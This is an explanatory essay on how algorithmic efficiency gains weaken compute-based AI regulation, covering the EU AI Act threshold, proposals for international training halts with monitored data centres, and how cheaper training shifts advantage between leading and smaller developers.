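Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a threshold is set in FLOP rather than dollars, so cheaper hardware doesn't change which capabilities it covers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that lowering the threshold at the pace of algorithmic progress would keep it at the same level of capability.

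The table applies each rate to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column shows when one H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed could finish a run at the threshold within a year.

| Algorithmic rate | Threshold halves every | After three years | After five years | Years until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 17.7 months | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²³ | 14 |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²² | 6.1 |
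| 10x | 3.6 months | 10²² | 10²⁰ | 2.9 |
| 20x | 2.8 months | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 |

Legislators can either let a regulator revise the threshold or write a rule themselves that lowers it automatically. A regulator can respond to new evidence, but if a revision takes a year, the threshold will be 3 times too high if the rate of progress is 3x a year and 10 times too high if it is 10x. An automatic rule avoids that delay but writes a guess about the rate into law. If the rule assumes 3x a year and the true rate is 1.6x, after five years it will cover training runs 23 times smaller than intended. If the true rate is 10x, the threshold will be about 400 times too high after five years.

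*Training Compute Thresholds* also gives a reason to raise thresholds over time. If society gets better at defending itself, a given capability poses less risk, and regulators may want to focus on stronger models. How fast the threshold should fall therefore depends on defences as well as algorithmic progress.

Algorithmic progress can quickly make a fixed compute threshold less effective. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from 2023, had exceeded it by a factor of six. If the compute needed falls by 3x a year, a developer could match that model without reaching the threshold after 1.6 years. At 1.6x a year, it would take 3.8 years.

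Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading protein language models has recently grown 2.7x to 4.0x a year, depending on how many models it counts as leading. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover more of the newest models while missing more copies of older ones.

International agreements face the same problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers how governments could keep the option of halting advanced AI development. In his plan, states ban training runs above a compute threshold and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Algorithmic progress undermines the plan because states have to keep lowering the threshold, and dangerous training eventually fits on groups of chips too small for anyone to monitor.

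Barnett cites rates from 3x to 60x a year and concludes that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably also require limits on AI research. That conclusion is persuasive near 60x, where the compute needed halves every two months. At 1.6x, a halt could last a few years before its compute threshold needed a large change. The rate therefore affects whether an agreement would need to limit research, which is hard to verify.

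Inspectors would also have to account for more of each data centre's work. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records what its chips do, inspectors check the records, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 8 per cent of a year's work, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92 per cent to rule one out. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for the same result by 1.6x a year, they would have to account for 98 per cent after three years. At 3x a year the figure would be 99.7 per cent, and at 10x they would have to account for all but less than a hundredth of 1 per cent.

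### Who benefits when training gets cheaper?

Pilz, Heim and Brown use one formula to explain both the wider access to older capabilities and the leaders' continuing advantage:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts dollars into FLOP and f_a converts FLOP into performance. An improvement in either function helps every developer, so the largest investor reaches a new capability first, a company with a moderate budget later and an individual last.

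A developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget has to wait until costs have fallen 1,000-fold, which takes 8.6 years if algorithmic progress is 1.6x a year, 4.8 years at 3x and 2.1 years at 20x. Pilz, Heim and Brown want governments to use this time to prepare defences, and want leading developers to test their models and share what they find. At 20x, governments would have less than half as long to prepare as at 3x, the algorithmic rate in the 4.2x forecast.

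Secret methods can make the delay longer than the formula implies, and published weights can end it early.

Pilz, Heim and Brown acknowledge that leaders may lose their advantage when performance approaches a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will erode leaders' advantage more generally. They compare a developer who spends $1,000 every year with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by 3.6 each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4x a year and algorithms improve 2.8x. Under their scaling law, the difference in loss between the two models grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because even huge increases in compute eventually reduce the loss very little.

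Changing the algorithmic rate in their formula to 1.6x moves the peak to 4.8 years, and changing it to 10x moves the peak to 2.0 years. The exponent of the scaling law matters more. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data.

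A smaller difference in loss may still matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes the earlier paper's three authors, shows that the result depends on the measure. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on a test, developers with small budgets eventually catch up. If it has no maximum and rises quickly enough with compute, the leader keeps an advantage.

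Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times more compute. A leader with 8,100 times as much compute as a follower would then make a quarter as many errors. If their error rates are 1 and 4 per cent, the gap is 3 percentage points. Once both have cut their errors tenfold, to 0.1 and 0.4 per cent, the gap is only 0.3 points, but the follower still makes four times as many errors. A user who needs a model to be right most of the time can choose either, but one who needs it to work for days without a mistake will prefer the leader's.

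The choice of measure also matters for policy, because overseeing a few large companies is enough only as long as the greatest risks require the best model.

### Choosing without a reliable rate

A forecaster can give a range instead of a single rate, but the range may be too wide to act on. With the interval of 1.5x to 64x a year from Ho and colleagues, and hardware progress of 1.4x a year, a $10 million run would cost between $14 and $1.1 million after three years. People can also quote whichever end suits them. It is more useful to find the rate at which the decision changes. For example, a three-year, $10,000 safeguard on Evo 2 cannot succeed if the rate is above about 7x a year. Deciding whether progress in DNA models is faster than that is easier than estimating the rate exactly.

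The hardware-only rate is useful for rejecting plans. At 1.4x a year, a safeguard that costs $20,000 to undo today would cost about $7,300 to undo after three years, so it would fall below a $10,000 target even if algorithms stopped improving. A plan that passes this test may still fail, because the evidence gives no reason to expect algorithms to stop improving. Relying on the 13.7 years in the table would therefore be reckless. Chip rents also rose in 2026, so 1.4x a year isn't a true minimum.

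Regular measurement limits how long an error can compound. A forecaster who assumes 3x a year when the true rate is 10x will be off by a factor of 37 after three years, but by only 3.3 if a new measurement corrects the rate after the first year. Epoch AI tracks efficiency gains on its page *AI software progress*. Measuring the rate every year is hard because few comparable models come out in one year, test makers keep changing their tests, and companies keep their best methods secret. A public body could avoid some of these problems by paying a team to reach the same performance targets every year with the best published methods. Small training runs would be cheap, but the results might not apply to large ones.

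Rules could also depend on what a model can do, which would remove the need to forecast algorithmic progress. A developer would face stricter requirements once its model showed a dangerous ability in testing, however little compute it had used. But many capability tests have to wait until the model exists, whereas a regulator can count FLOP during training. Barnett argues that testing a finished model may be too late, because other states can't verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, and somebody training a model in secret won't submit it for testing.

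Regulators could use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do. The threshold would have to be low enough to allow for fast algorithmic progress. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold each year, a threshold would have to start at 10²² FLOP to cover today's 10²⁵ FLOP capability for three years without revision. One H100 can do that much computation in about ten months, so the rule would impose testing costs on many university groups and small companies whose models pose little risk.
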